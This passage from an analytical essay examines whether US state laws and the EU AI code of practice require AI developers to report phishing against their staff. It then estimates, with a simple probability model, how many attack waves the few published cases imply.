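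New York copied the condition about death or injury in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Earlier versions were broader. An early draft on the New York State Senate's website covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the version before the amendment, developers would have had to report theft of weights and unauthorised access to them, according to the National Law Review. Even those versions would probably not have covered an email that a filter stopped.

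The final New York law requires faster reporting than California's. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that fines for failing to report start at $1 million and that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

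Outsiders will learn little from the reports that companies do file. Nobody can obtain California's incident reports through public records requests, and companies may redact what they consider trade secrets even before legislators see them (CalMatters, 2025). New York's reports are also exempt from disclosure. Both states will produce annual summaries, but with only anonymised, combined information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's begin a year later. A summary that lists no incidents would be consistent with any number of phishing attempts.

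The EU code comes closest to covering attempts on staff. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has put online, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is killed or injured. The chapter's definition of weight theft includes theft by an unauthorised outsider, so a phisher who stole model weights would probably trigger a report. The wording leaves some doubt because the duty to report depends on the model's involvement in the breach, and a stolen model is involved only as the thing taken.

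The code also defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A blocked email aimed at someone with access to model weights might qualify. But companies have to include near misses only when these are part of a pattern that the company can reasonably connect to a serious incident, and even then they can leave them out of the initial report. The European Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), but the reports go to regulators under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

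In the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the hacker reportedly took design details from a staff forum, did not reach the systems that held the models, and injured nobody. Neither state's law would have required a report. The EU code probably wouldn't have either, since nothing suggests that a model was involved. Research notes may be what a phisher is most likely to steal from an AI developer, and none of the three rules clearly covers their theft.

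### How much the silence is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of publication. Suppose that state-linked groups have sent either 2 or 20 waves of phishing to AI developers' staff since 2024. If there were *n* waves and each had the same chance *p* of becoming public, independently of the others, then:

**chance of at most one public wave = (1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹**

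The first term is the chance that no wave becomes public, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. With 20 waves and a 5% chance of each becoming public, the terms are about 36% and 38%, so the chance that at most one becomes public is about 74%.

| Chance that a wave becomes public | At most one public, if there were 20 waves | At most one public, if there were 2 waves | Support for 2 waves over 20 |
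|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 99.8% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 30% | Under 1% | 91% | 119 to 1 |

The last column is the third divided by the second, using unrounded figures. If someone starts out thinking 2 waves and 20 waves are equally likely, the first case would raise their probability for 2 waves only from 50% to about 58%. The second case would raise it to more than 99%.

These numbers are illustrative, but the earlier stages suggest which row is more realistic. If people notice half of all waves, connect 40% of those to a state, and publish a quarter of the ones they connect, then 5% become public (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). To reach 30%, they might need to notice 80%, connect 75% of those, and publish half of the ones they connect. That seems optimistic, given that OpenAI needed a tip to learn about SweetSpecter, kept the 2023 break-in quiet, and has no clear legal duty to report either kind of case.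 About 5% seems more plausible, though the figure could be lower.

The calculation treats one public case and none as the same result, which matters when publication is rare. If each wave has a 5% chance of being published, 2 waves would most likely produce no public cases. The chance of exactly one is 9.5% with 2 waves and 38% with 20, so the SweetSpecter case would favour 20 waves by about 4 to 1. At a 30% chance of publication, exactly one public case still favours 2 waves, by about 61 to 1. If OpenAI's March 2025 remark referred to a second campaign, the evidence would shift further towards 20.

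The small number of published attempts puts some limit on how many there were. Even if each wave had only a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing at most one out of 93 would be just below 5%. If each had a 30% chance, 14 waves would be enough to bring the chance of seeing at most one below 5%. Hundreds of separate waves would therefore be surprising unless almost none of them became public, which could be true if most went unnoticed.

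These results all assume that each wave has an independent chance of becoming public, which is clearly wrong. If OpenAI's executives decide not to discuss attacks on staff, that decision covers every wave the company detects, so twenty unpublished waves would mostly reflect one decision.

If a company applies one publication policy to every wave of attacks, a low number of published attempts is considerably weaker evidence that there were few attempts. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give each wave a 5% or a 30% chance of publication. The chance of at most one wave being published is then about 37% with 20 waves and 95% with 2, which favours 2 waves by about 2.6 to 1. If each wave instead had an independent 17.5% chance, the average of the two policies, the ratio would be about 8.7 to 1. If the policy is never to publish, the company's silence is no evidence of how often it is attacked.

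An attempt is more likely to become public when several companies can report it, because they don't all follow the same publication policy. Proofpoint wrote about the May 2024 emails five months before OpenAI did. But an outside company can publish only what it sees, and if only the AI developer's own systems record an attempt, the developer alone decides whether to publish it.
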